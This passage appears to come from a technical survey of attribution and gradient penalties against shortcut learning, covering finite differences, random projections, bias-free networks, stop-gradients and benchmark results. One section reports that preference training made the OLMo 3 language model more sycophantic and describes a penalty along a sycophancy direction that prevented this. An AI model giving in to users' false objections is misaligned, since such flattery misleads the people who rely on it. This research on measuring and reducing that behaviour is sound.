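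Fel and colleagues penalize three attributions that take finite steps along a concept direction v inside the network. One adds random noise along v, one deletes the activation's coordinate along v, and one replaces that coordinate with another example's. When everything above the penalized layer is linear with weights w, all three penalties are multiples of (w·v)², so they differ only in strength. Fel and colleagues prove that if some solution minimizes the task loss without using the concept, each penalty selects such a solution at any positive λ. In a nonlinear network, the choice of penalty matters because each one compares different pairs of points.

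### Finding a direction and a step size

With thousands of masked pixels, no single direction is the obvious choice. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) compute the loss's input gradient, rescale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and penalize the squared finite difference of the loss along d. The loss's slope along d is the gradient's length, so this penalty approximates the squared length that Drucker and Le Cun penalized.

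The same idea works for a mask penalty if the step follows only the masked part of the gradient. With a mask of zeros and ones, the slope of f along that direction is the length of the masked gradient, so its square is the usual mask penalty. In PyTorch, with the correct-class log-odds as the output:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
score = log_odds(model(x), y)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(score.sum(), x, retain_graph=True)
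d = F.normalize((mask * g).flatten(1), dim=1).view_as(x)
moved = log_odds(model(x.detach() + h * d), y)
penalty = ((moved - score) / h).pow(2).mean()
```

The code doesn't record the first backward pass, so it treats d as a constant. For small h this still gives the correct parameter gradient, because the derivative of the squared length of g is 2g·∂g, which equals twice the length of g times the change in slope along the fixed direction d.

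Finite differences first need a backward pass to find the direction. With 50 layers, the code above takes 248 products, compared with 199 for double backpropagation. Karakida and colleagues report the opposite ranking for parameter gradients, with about 6L products for finite differences and 9L for double backpropagation, including the products that form the weight gradients. Their residual networks trained more than twice as fast with finite differences on an A100 GPU. Their count doesn't apply to penalties on input gradients, for which double backpropagation needs only 6L products by the same measure.

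To penalize input gradients, Finlay and Oberman used finite differences because they considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks. They trained an ImageNet model in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, which was 50% longer than ordinary training. Finite differences don't reduce the number of matrix products here, so any advantage over double backpropagation would have to come from lower memory use or faster code for first derivatives.

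Unlike a fixed direction, a direction d that follows the gradient is zero wherever the masked gradient is zero, as it was at (1, −1). The second point then coincides with the first, and the penalty misses the dependence however large h is.

The approximation error depends on how much the function bends within one step. Finlay and Oberman bound it by ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the largest error of a linear approximation within distance h. They want this error to be small for its own sake, because a ReLU network's loss can rise steeply close to an input where its gradient is small. A finite-difference penalty reduces both this error and the gradient, so it can be better for robustness than the exact penalty.

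Steps can also be too short. Many large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a logit near 10 has a slope of 1 and the step is 0.01, the true change of 0.01 rounds to either 0 or 0.0625, so the estimated slope is 0 or 6.25. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the output changes the estimated slope by only about 0.0001. Karakida and colleagues also saw numerical instability when their steps were too small. In low precision, a finite difference therefore needs a step large enough that it measures an average slope, even if the developer doesn't want an average.

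### Random projections

A penalty on the squared size of the full Jacobian J, which covers all C logits, needs a double backpropagation for each class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace these with one. They draw a random vector v̂ of length 1 with an entry for each class, combine the logits with those weights, and penalize the input gradient of the combination. On average this gives the full penalty:

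$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat v}\left[\lVert \hat v^{\top}J\rVert^2\right].$$

Squaring a single draw causes no bias here because the target is an average of squares. One-sample expected gradients were biased because the target there was the square of an average. The single-draw estimate is still noisy, most of all when all the logit gradients lie along one line. For ten classes, its standard deviation is then 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar examples reduces this to 12% of the true value.

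In Hoffman and colleagues' test on MNIST with batches of 100, one projection gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian size as the exact penalty. The size fell from 32.9 to 1.1, compared with 4.6 under weight decay, and test accuracy stayed at about 99%. Training took 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their algorithm correctly includes a factor of C, the number of classes, but the printed formula for the sample average omits it. Without this factor, the penalty for a thousand classes is a thousand times too weak.

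Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used this projection in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017). The projection reduced the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes and didn't lower accuracy. They also found that penalizing the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities.

As published, the method makes the whole function flatter and doesn't target any feature. A network can satisfy it by becoming less sensitive to everything, and a shortcut that occupies a few pixels contributes little to the total. But each projection returns a derivative for every input feature, so a developer can apply a mask before squaring:

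```python
v = torch.randn_like(logits)
v = v - v.mean(1, keepdim=True)
g, = torch.autograd.grad((v * logits).sum(), x, create_graph=True)
penalty = (mask * g).pow(2).sum() / len(x)
```

Normal random weights make the factor C unnecessary. Subtracting their mean removes anything the network adds equally to all logits, which closes the loophole in single-logit penalties. For each masked feature, the expected penalty is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the class's logit derivative and the average derivative across classes. This penalty doesn't vanish when two classes tie, whereas the gradient of the summed log-probabilities can, but it can't single out one class.

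The random vector can also have an entry for each input feature. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) draws a normal vector u of this kind and computes Ju in one forward-mode pass. The squared length of Ju again averages to the squared size of the Jacobian. Because u is a direction in the input space, one can leave out directions that the penalty should ignore, including, in that paper, the direction of x itself.

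Restricting u to the masked features gives a mask penalty. The average of (g·u)² is then the sum of the squared derivatives for those features, so contributions that cancel in one draw still count in the average. The standard deviation of (g·u)² for a single draw is about 1.4 times its mean, no matter how many features the mask covers.

Random directions can also be combined with finite steps, which requires neither a second differentiation nor an initial gradient. At (1, −1) in the one-unit example, adding standard normal noise to x₂ turns the unit on 16% of the time. The average squared change in output is 0.075, which gives training a signal there that neither the exact gradient nor the gradient-directed step provides.

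| Direction of the finite step | Products with 50 layers | What the penalty constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 198 | The net effect of moving that way, in which features can cancel |
| Masked gradient | 248 | The size of the masked gradient, wherever it isn't already zero |
| Random, on masked features only | 198 | The response to changes in any masked feature, with more noise |

A cruder substitute for penalizing the full Jacobian is to penalize each layer's Jacobian separately. Hoffman and colleagues say this restricts the network more than necessary, and they cite reports of lower ordinary accuracy with little gain in robustness. Two layers can each be very sensitive to their inputs even if the second doesn't respond to the directions in which the first amplifies the shortcut. The layer-by-layer penalty is then large even though the network's output doesn't depend on the shortcut.

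### Networks without bias terms

Integrated gradients are expensive because the gradient changes along the path. Hesse and colleagues choose networks in which it doesn't. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies every sum inside the network by α. No sum changes sign, so no gate flips, and the output is also multiplied by α:

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

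Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives α times the gradient at αx on the left and α times the gradient at x on the right. The two gradients are therefore equal, and the integral from a zero baseline is trivial:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,0)=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In these networks, gradient times input exactly equals integrated gradients, so it satisfies completeness, and it requires computing only one gradient. The networks can't represent the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because the function needs a bias to flatten out at x = 1.

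Because no gates flip along the path, the error that sampled integrated gradients make in a ReLU network also disappears. There is no boundary term to miss, so automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative of each example's attribution wherever that derivative exists. Changes in the parameters can still flip gates at the input itself. Those gates then flip along the whole path at once and the attribution jumps, so averages over a batch still have the problem described earlier.

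Removing the biases cost little accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses, and how far gradient times input was from integrated gradients computed numerically:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Average difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
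| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The ResNet-50, a variant without normalization layers, lost the most, at 1.44 points. Ordinary batch normalization adds its own bias, so deleting the other layers' biases wouldn't leave the network free of biases.

Hesse and colleagues timed training with an attribution penalty on a ResNet-50, using an A100 GPU and batches of two images. An iteration with their method took 0.0086 seconds and used 4.21 GB of memory. Expected gradients with 32 baselines took 1.12 seconds and used 14.57 GB, which is 130 times the time and 3.5 times the memory. Based on the number of matrix products, the expected slowdown is only about 32 times, so the implementation or the timing probably accounts for the rest. Batches of two are also unusually small. A factor of 30 is a safer guide, and it would still turn a day of training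 into a month.

In their version of the mortality experiment, Hesse and colleagues searched five values of λ between 0.01 and 100 for each kind of attribution. The bias-free network had a higher AUC than all the other methods that use one gradient per example, including one-sample expected gradients. Removing the biases made almost no difference without a penalty, so the gain came from the attributions. Expected gradients needed 32 baselines to match the bias-free network and did slightly better with more, which they attribute to the network's fixed baseline and lack of biases.

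The fixed baseline matters most for a mask penalty. A feature whose value is zero gets zero attribution, and pixels are usually rescaled so that zero is an average shade. If a shortcut sometimes appears as a patch of that shade, the penalty doesn't constrain it in those images. A penalty on expected gradients would, because their baselines vary.

The method also rules out two earlier recommendations. The first is to use a smooth activation, because softplus, GELU and SiLU don't scale with their input. Softmax attention and layer normalization don't either, so standard transformers are excluded too. The second is to attribute the log-odds of the correct class when there are more than two classes. Doubling all the logits doesn't double these log-odds, so their gradient times input isn't their integrated gradient. The correct logit minus the average of the others does double, and like the log-odds,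 it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit.

### Penalizing at an internal layer

Penalizing the gradient at layer m = 40 of a 50-layer network takes 119 products instead of 199, as counted earlier. If the lower 40 layers are also frozen, their activations can be stored and reused, and training the top ten layers takes 39 products with the penalty and 19 without. A penalty on the pixel gradient would take 159, because its computation has to go through the frozen layers as well.

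The penalty then constrains how the upper layers respond to a direction in the activations, and pixels are a different matter. Let h be the activations at layer m and v the penalized direction, with length 1. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \left(v^{\top}\nabla_h f\right)\left(v^{\top}\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right) + \left(\nabla_h f\right)_{\perp}^{\top}\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i},$$

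where ⊥ marks the part of the gradient perpendicular to v. The penalty shrinks the first term. A background pixel can still affect the output through the second, if it changes the activations in any other direction that the upper layers use.

When the lower layers are trainable, they can move the concept into that second term. Fel and colleagues analyze a linear model with an encoder h = Wx and an output w·Ph, where P removes the direction that originally carried the concept. This is the limit of a very strong penalty. The column of W that reads the unwanted feature x• changes at the rate

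$$\dot W_{\bullet} = -(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,x_{\bullet}\right],$$

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. While the feature would still help to predict the label, the expectation isn't zero. A new encoding therefore starts growing at once, along Pw, which is the direction the output layer already reads. That is why the penalized direction in their bird experiments had to be recomputed during training. Freezing the lower layers prevents the move, at the cost of leaving them unable to adapt.

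Training can also lower a plain gradient penalty at an internal layer without changing what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases of layer m by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. However, the gradient with respect to the activations at layer m falls to a tenth, and the squared penalty to a hundredth. Gradient times input isn't affected, because the activations grow by the same factor. Normalizing the activations or penalizing the size of the weights also limits the effect.

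In the largest application so far, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer one response to the other in about 125,000 pairs. This training makes the model more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the examples look sycophantic. The researchers took the average difference in activations between replies that gave in to a user's false objection and replies that held firm, and penalized gradient times input along this direction after block 17 of 32. They re-estimated the direction every ten steps.

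Sycophancy stayed close to its level before the training, and the model kept the benchmark gains. The same penalty worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. Gradient times input contains a derivative, so training on it requires a second differentiation, and these results are good evidence that this is feasible through the upper layers at those sizes. The finite-step penalties, which need only first derivatives, did not give comparable results here.

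The penalty at layer 17 changed the lower layers a great deal. When Fel and colleagues copied blocks from the penalized 7-billion-parameter model into one trained without the penalty, five consecutive blocks ending at or just above layer 17 recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, while single blocks above that layer recovered none. The original direction became a slightly worse detector of the concept, with an AUC of 0.931 instead of 0.981, but a newly fitted linear detector was still perfect. So the penalty can alter the layers below it without determining what they represent.

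### Stopping the gradient through one factor

Let z be the activations at an internal layer and s the output. Gradient times input along a direction v is φ = (v·∇s)(v·z), and the parameter gradient of the penalty ½φ² is

$$\varphi\left[(v^{\top}z)\,\frac{\partial\,(v^{\top}\nabla s)}{\partial\theta} + \rho\,(v^{\top}\nabla s)\,\frac{\partial\,(v^{\top}z)}{\partial\theta}\right],$$

with ρ = 1. A stop-gradient on the activation factor sets ρ to 0, so the penalty no longer pushes the lower layers to stop representing the concept.

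Fel and colleagues varied ρ in the bird experiment and tested whether the original background detector still worked after training. For small ρ, it worked as well as in a model trained without the penalty. Above a critical value of ρ, it abruptly failed, and this value was lower for stronger penalties. A partial stop-gradient is therefore risky, since a ρ that is safe at one penalty strength λ may be too large at another. Setting ρ to 0 is the dependable choice for anyone who wants to keep monitoring the concept inside the model. Doing so saves no computation, because the remaining term is the one with the mixed derivative.

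Stopping the gradient through the other factor, the sensitivity v·∇s, does save computation. The sensitivity becomes a constant weight, so ordinary backpropagation through the activations is enough. With 50 layers and a penalty at layer 40, this takes 109 products instead of 119. Training can then lower the penalty only by reducing the concept's presence in the activations, mostly where the output is sensitive to it. This version is useless for input features. A pixel's value doesn't depend on any parameter, so the penalty's gradient is zero.

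The choice of stop-gradient may have little effect on the output, as a model with two parameters illustrates. Let the activation be z = ex and the output s = rz, with x = 1, so that gradient times input is re. Suppose the training labels reward using this feature, with a task loss of ½(re − 1)², and add the penalty ½λ(re)². With very small training steps from positive starting values, all three versions bring re to 1/(1 + λ), which is one half for λ = 1. Without a stop-gradient, training ends there. With a stop-gradient on the activation, e keeps growing and r keeps shrinking to compensate, because the task loss still pushes e up and the penalty no longer opposes it. With a stop-gradient on the sensitivity, r grows and e shrinks instead.

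In this model, the output ends up depending on the feature equally in all three cases, but the feature's trace in the activations grows in one case, settles in another and fades in the third. Neither stop-gradient version has a stable end point, so the scale of the activations needs monitoring unless normalization or weight decay keeps it stable.

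## Do the approximations lead to different models?

The approximations do not always lead to different models. If the part of the network above the penalized layer is affine (linear plus a constant) and the layers below it are frozen, seven common attributions lead to the same model once λ is adjusted. The differences are larger when training can change the layers below, or when the penalty covers many input pixels of a deep network.

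### The affine case

Fel and colleagues prove the equivalence for an output s(z) = w·z + b, where z is a vector of fixed activations. Let v be the unit direction of the forbidden concept, and let a = v·z be an example's coordinate along it, with an average of zero. The slope of s along v is w·v at every point, so each attribution is w·v times a factor that doesn't depend on w:

| Attribution | Value, up to sign | Average of its square |
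|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | w·v | (w·v)² |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, deletion | a (w·v) | E[a²] (w·v)² |
| Noise | ξ (w·v) | σ² (w·v)² |
| Shuffling | (ã − a)(w·v) | 2 Var(a) (w·v)² |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the activations. Integrated gradients and deletion both compare z with a copy whose coordinate along v is zero. The noise ξ has variance σ², and ã is the coordinate of a different example chosen at random. The constant for shuffling contains the same factor of 2 as one-sample expected gradients in a linear model.

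All the constants are positive as long as the coordinate varies and σ isn't zero, so each penalty is zero exactly when w·v = 0. Suppose some readout with w·v = 0 reaches the lowest possible task loss. Its penalty is zero, so no readout can have a lower total loss, and any readout that matches its total must also have the lowest task loss and w·v = 0. This holds for every positive λ, so the constants don't affect which readouts are optimal. The loss-gradient penalty is an exception, because it is also zero at exact fits that use the concept.

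Often every task-optimal readout uses the concept, because the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut. The constants then matter, but only because they rescale λ. For example, let the label y have variance 1, let the forbidden feature be a = 3y, and let the intended feature be y plus noise of variance 0.1. With the squared loss (s − y)² and λ = 1, the forbidden feature still accounts for 47% of the model's response to y under the gradient penalty, 9% under gradient times input, and 5% under shuffling. Multiplying λ by 9 makes the gradient penalty equal to the gradient-times-input penalty, and multiplying λ by 18 makes it equal to the shuffling penalty. A comparison that uses the same λ for all three would therefore mostly measure their constants.

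A deep network violates two of the proof's assumptions. The layers above the penalty usually aren't affine, and training the layers below changes the activations. A result from a linear model may therefore not hold for a deep network. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that some other kinds of regularization reduced reliance on a shortcut in linear models but not in neural networks.

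### Frozen layers below the penalty

Making only the readout nonlinear made little difference in Fel and colleagues' bird experiment. When the DINOv2 encoder was frozen, all seven penalties gave a worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background) above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a three-layer GELU readout.

They also trained a linear readout on a frozen encoder to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no one else did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% after training on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap when the direction was based on drain labels. The test set is too small to rank the penalties, since each group has only 25 patients and one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

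The choice of the direction v mattered much more. On the frozen bird activations, a gradient-times-input penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% when v was the difference between the average activations on water and on land, and about 80% when v came from a logistic classifier trained to detect the background. The direction with the best statistical separation between the two backgrounds did worst, at just over 60%.

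A good detector's direction can be a poor one to penalize because it is tilted to reduce the effect of variation unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept moves the activations along v = (1, 0), and the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The best linear detector points along (2, −1). A readout with weights w = (1, 2) is perpendicular to the detector, so a penalty along the detector's direction is zero, but the output still responds to the concept because w·v is 1. Switching from gradients to integrated gradients wouldn't fix this.

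### Trainable layers below the penalty

When Fel and colleagues trained the whole DINOv2 encoder, penalties at the last layer gave the worst-group accuracies of 93% to 97.7% reported earlier, up from 51.6% without a penalty. Penalties at block 9, an intermediate layer, gave a lower and wider range, from 85.9% for gradient times input to 93.8% for shuffling. All figures are averages over three training runs.

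These ranges are small relative to the size of the test set. The test set has 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so each of the four groups has 128 images. The spread corresponds to about 6 images at the last layer and about 10 at block 9. The results are therefore weak evidence for a ranking among the penalties, though they are strong evidence that using any of them is better than using none.

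The penalties differ more clearly in their effect on what the encoder represents, because of the constants in the table. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and noise, the constant is 1 or σ², which the encoder can't change. In the affine case, these penalties vanish only if w·v does, which means the readout stops using the background. For gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion, the constant is E[a²], and for shuffling it is 2 Var(a). The encoder can change both. If it maps land and water pictures to the same coordinate, the penalty vanishes even though the readout would still respond to that coordinate.

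In a simplified case, which of the two happens depends on the starting values. Suppose training minimizes only the penalty ½r²e², where r is the readout's sensitivity along v and e is the size of the concept's coordinate. In very small steps, r falls at the rate re² and e at the rate r²e, so r² − e² stays constant and the smaller of the two reaches zero. Starting from r = 2 and e = 1, training ends with e = 0 and r = 1.73, so the encoder has dropped the concept and the readout is still sensitive to it. A lower learning rate for the encoder, which is common in fine-tuning, makes it more likely that the readout changes instead.

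In the trained networks, the average last-layer activations for the four combinations of bird and background stayed apart under the gradient penalty, but under gradient times input, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged for each type of bird. Both classifiers ignore the background, but only the encoder trained with the gradient penalty would still be useful for recognizing habitats.

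Training doesn't necessarily remove a concept just because removing it would satisfy the penalty. At block 9, the background remained readable under every penalty, including those with an input factor. The accuracy ranking of the penalties also changed with the layer. At the last layer, the most accurate penalties were among those the encoder can satisfy by removing the background, but at block 9, gradient times input was the least accurate.

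The choice of attribution determined the outcome in Fel and colleagues' experiment on the language model OLMo 3. Gradient times input prevented the rise in sycophancy, but noise and shuffling did not, although both had worked on the birds. The encoder's ability to remove the concept can't explain this, because shuffling allows it and noise doesn't, yet both failed. Fel and colleagues suspect that these two methods need some trace of the unwanted behavior in the training examples, and the preference data contained almost none. They didn't isolate this cause, so differences in tuning or in the nonlinearity of the upper layers could also have contributed.

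Fel and colleagues did not remeasure these models with integrated gradients on the pixels, but showing the same bird on both backgrounds is a more direct test of whether a model depends on the background. In another experiment, they used their penalties to train two readouts on a frozen DINOv3, one to recognize chainsaw pictures by the saw and the other by the wood, and then checked the result by masking pixels. Masking the wood lowered the wood readout's logit by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. Masking the saw lowered the saw readout's logit by about 63%. The penalty on internal directions therefore changed how the output responded to changes in the picture itself.

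### Penalizing one attribution and measuring another

Penalties on pixels have produced larger differences. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of correcting a model on the same data. One dataset was a version of Decoy MNIST with clothing pictures instead of digits. The same network reached 89.1% when trained without the gray squares.

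After training, they measured attributions with three methods: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in output. It is only an approximation, but it measures the effect of finite changes, and none of the methods penalized it. The last three columns give the percentage of the square's area that each method highlighted:

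| Training method | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 87.6% | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 76.7% | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the object | 58.2% | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
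| Extra copies with the square randomized | 87.7% | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

Influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would affect the model, also need second derivatives. The penalties on input gradients and on Grad-CAM each had the lowest score on their own measure, which Friedrich and colleagues call overfitting to the explanation method. The Grad-CAM penalty's accuracy is about 11 points below that of the input-gradient penalty, even though it looks best in the Grad-CAM column.

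LIME ranks the methods almost exactly as test accuracy does, with only the two nearly tied methods at the bottom swapped. This agreement is encouraging because no method optimized the LIME measure, but it covers just seven training methods on one dataset. The match was looser on the corresponding digit dataset, where all six corrections were within 2.5 points of one another.

After training with the input-gradient penalty, LIME still highlighted 27.4% of the square, even though accuracy had fully recovered. This percentage measures the highlighted area in a rescaled map, so it can stay high even when the square has little effect on the output. A nonzero score after training therefore doesn't prove that a penalty failed.

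Friedrich and colleagues included another control, in which the mask marked a patch that contained neither the object nor the square. On the digits, the contextual-decomposition penalty improved accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with these irrelevant masks, so most of its benefit there didn't come from penalizing the square. The input-gradient penalty improved accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and by only 3.3 with irrelevant ones.

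### The gradient at a point and the worst gradient nearby

Perhaps the closest comparison of approximations to a gradient penalty comes from Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They penalized the masked input gradient at the training example, its average over noisy copies, or its largest value when the masked features change within a set range. Finding the true maximum is intractable, so they used the largest value among random samples, the largest value found by a gradient-based search, or an upper bound computed with interval arithmetic. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four image datasets:

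| What the penalty uses | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | ISIC skin images | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient at the example | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Average over noisy copies | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Largest of random samples | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Largest found by search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
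| Upper bound | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an example changed little compared with using the gradient at the example itself. One likely reason is that opposite slopes cancel in an average, so the network can still depend on the feature. Worst-case penalties don't allow this cancellation. One-sample expected gradients don't allow it on average either, though they put less weight on rare, steep regions than a maximum does. The lack of cancellation could help explain why Erion and colleagues sometimes found that expected gradients had an advantage over plain gradients.

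The upper bound was best on three of the four datasets, but the plant results are noisy. Their standard deviation was over 20 points for the gradient at the example, the average and the random samples, compared with 1.1 for the upper bound. Interval bounds are also hard to scale, and Ghitu and colleagues did not report them for their larger image network or for text.

It is not entirely clear what the worst-case versions penalize. The stated objective uses the largest masked gradient, but the printed formulas for random sampling and the upper bound use the largest change in the gradient. Taken literally, these formulas would give zero penalty to a linear model that relied entirely on the shortcut, because its gradient never changes. The accuracy gains suggest that the training code also penalizes the gradient's size, or that the change in gradient is a good enough substitute for it in these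 nonlinear networks.

After training, Ghitu and colleagues computed guaranteed upper and lower limits for the masked gradients throughout the permitted range. This is stricter than checking the gradient at one point, though it can greatly overestimate the variation. On the decoy digits, the average gap between the limits was about 500 without a penalty, 4.4 with the ordinary gradient penalty and 0.93 with the upper-bound penalty, and accuracy rose as the gap narrowed.

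On the other datasets the connection was weaker. For the decoy skin images, the ordinary gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points but reduced the distance only from about 6,700 to 5,800. For the ISIC images, it gave by far the smallest distance, 0.0017, but lower accuracy than any of the worst-case penalties. Ghitu and colleagues explain that this network had also become insensitive to the relevant features.

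Heo and colleagues had found the same side effect in 2023. In their harder version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy takes up half of each picture. They compared the masked-gradient penalty with a robustness method that trains the network to give the right answer for any decoy within a set range. Average accuracy was 72.5% with the penalty and 68.1% with the robustness method.

When they measured the gradients on the training images again, the median gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with the robustness method, nearly 3,000 times larger. But relative to the gradient on the digit half, the decoy half's gradient was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with the robustness method. The penalty had reduced the network's sensitivity to the whole image, including the digit half it needed. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 96.9%.

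This remeasurement used the same kind of gradient that the penalty had reduced, so it can't detect dependence away from the training images. It does show why a comparison of two penalties needs to consider both the absolute size of the masked attributions and their size relative to the other attributions, along with accuracy when the shortcut changes.

### Checking with integrated gradients

In their 2026 benchmark, Dembinsky and colleagues penalized plain input gradients during training, then computed integrated gradients with 64 steps, a more exact check that most comparisons lack. They also computed five other attributions. The images show clothing items on photographic backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts: a colored patch, a background that matches the label, or a color tint over the whole image.

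In the convolutional network, the share of attribution on the object rose similarly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which measure how the output responds when parts of the image are hidden. The improvement therefore extended beyond the exact quantity in the penalty, and it transferred best to other attributions built from gradients.

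The models' behavior improved much less. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. The attribution penalties shifted the networks toward the object only slightly and inconsistently. Training on extra copies of the images with the background removed worked better for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Averaged over the benchmark, the best method of this kind raised accuracy without the shortcut by 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the attribution penalties. This kind of training was less effective against color tints, because removing the background leaves the tint on the object.

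Their normalization of the attributions may explain part of this gap. Their penalties divide each map by its total, so they constrain the background's share, not its absolute attribution. If the object and the background start with equal attribution, doubling the object's attribution lowers the background's share from one half to one third, even though the background affects the output as much as before. The background's share of integrated gradients would fall in the same way. A more exact attribution method therefore doesn't help if the summary statistic doesn't reflect how much the output still depends on the background.

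Testing on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label avoids this problem. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that popular attribution methods are poor guides to a model's behavior, so it compares training methods by their accuracy on additional datasets where the intended features should still predict the label. Such a test can't show which features a model uses in place of the shortcut, so attributions remain useful for finding a second one. In Friedrich and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment, penalizing the colored patches led the network's attributions to highlight the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that they had not known about.
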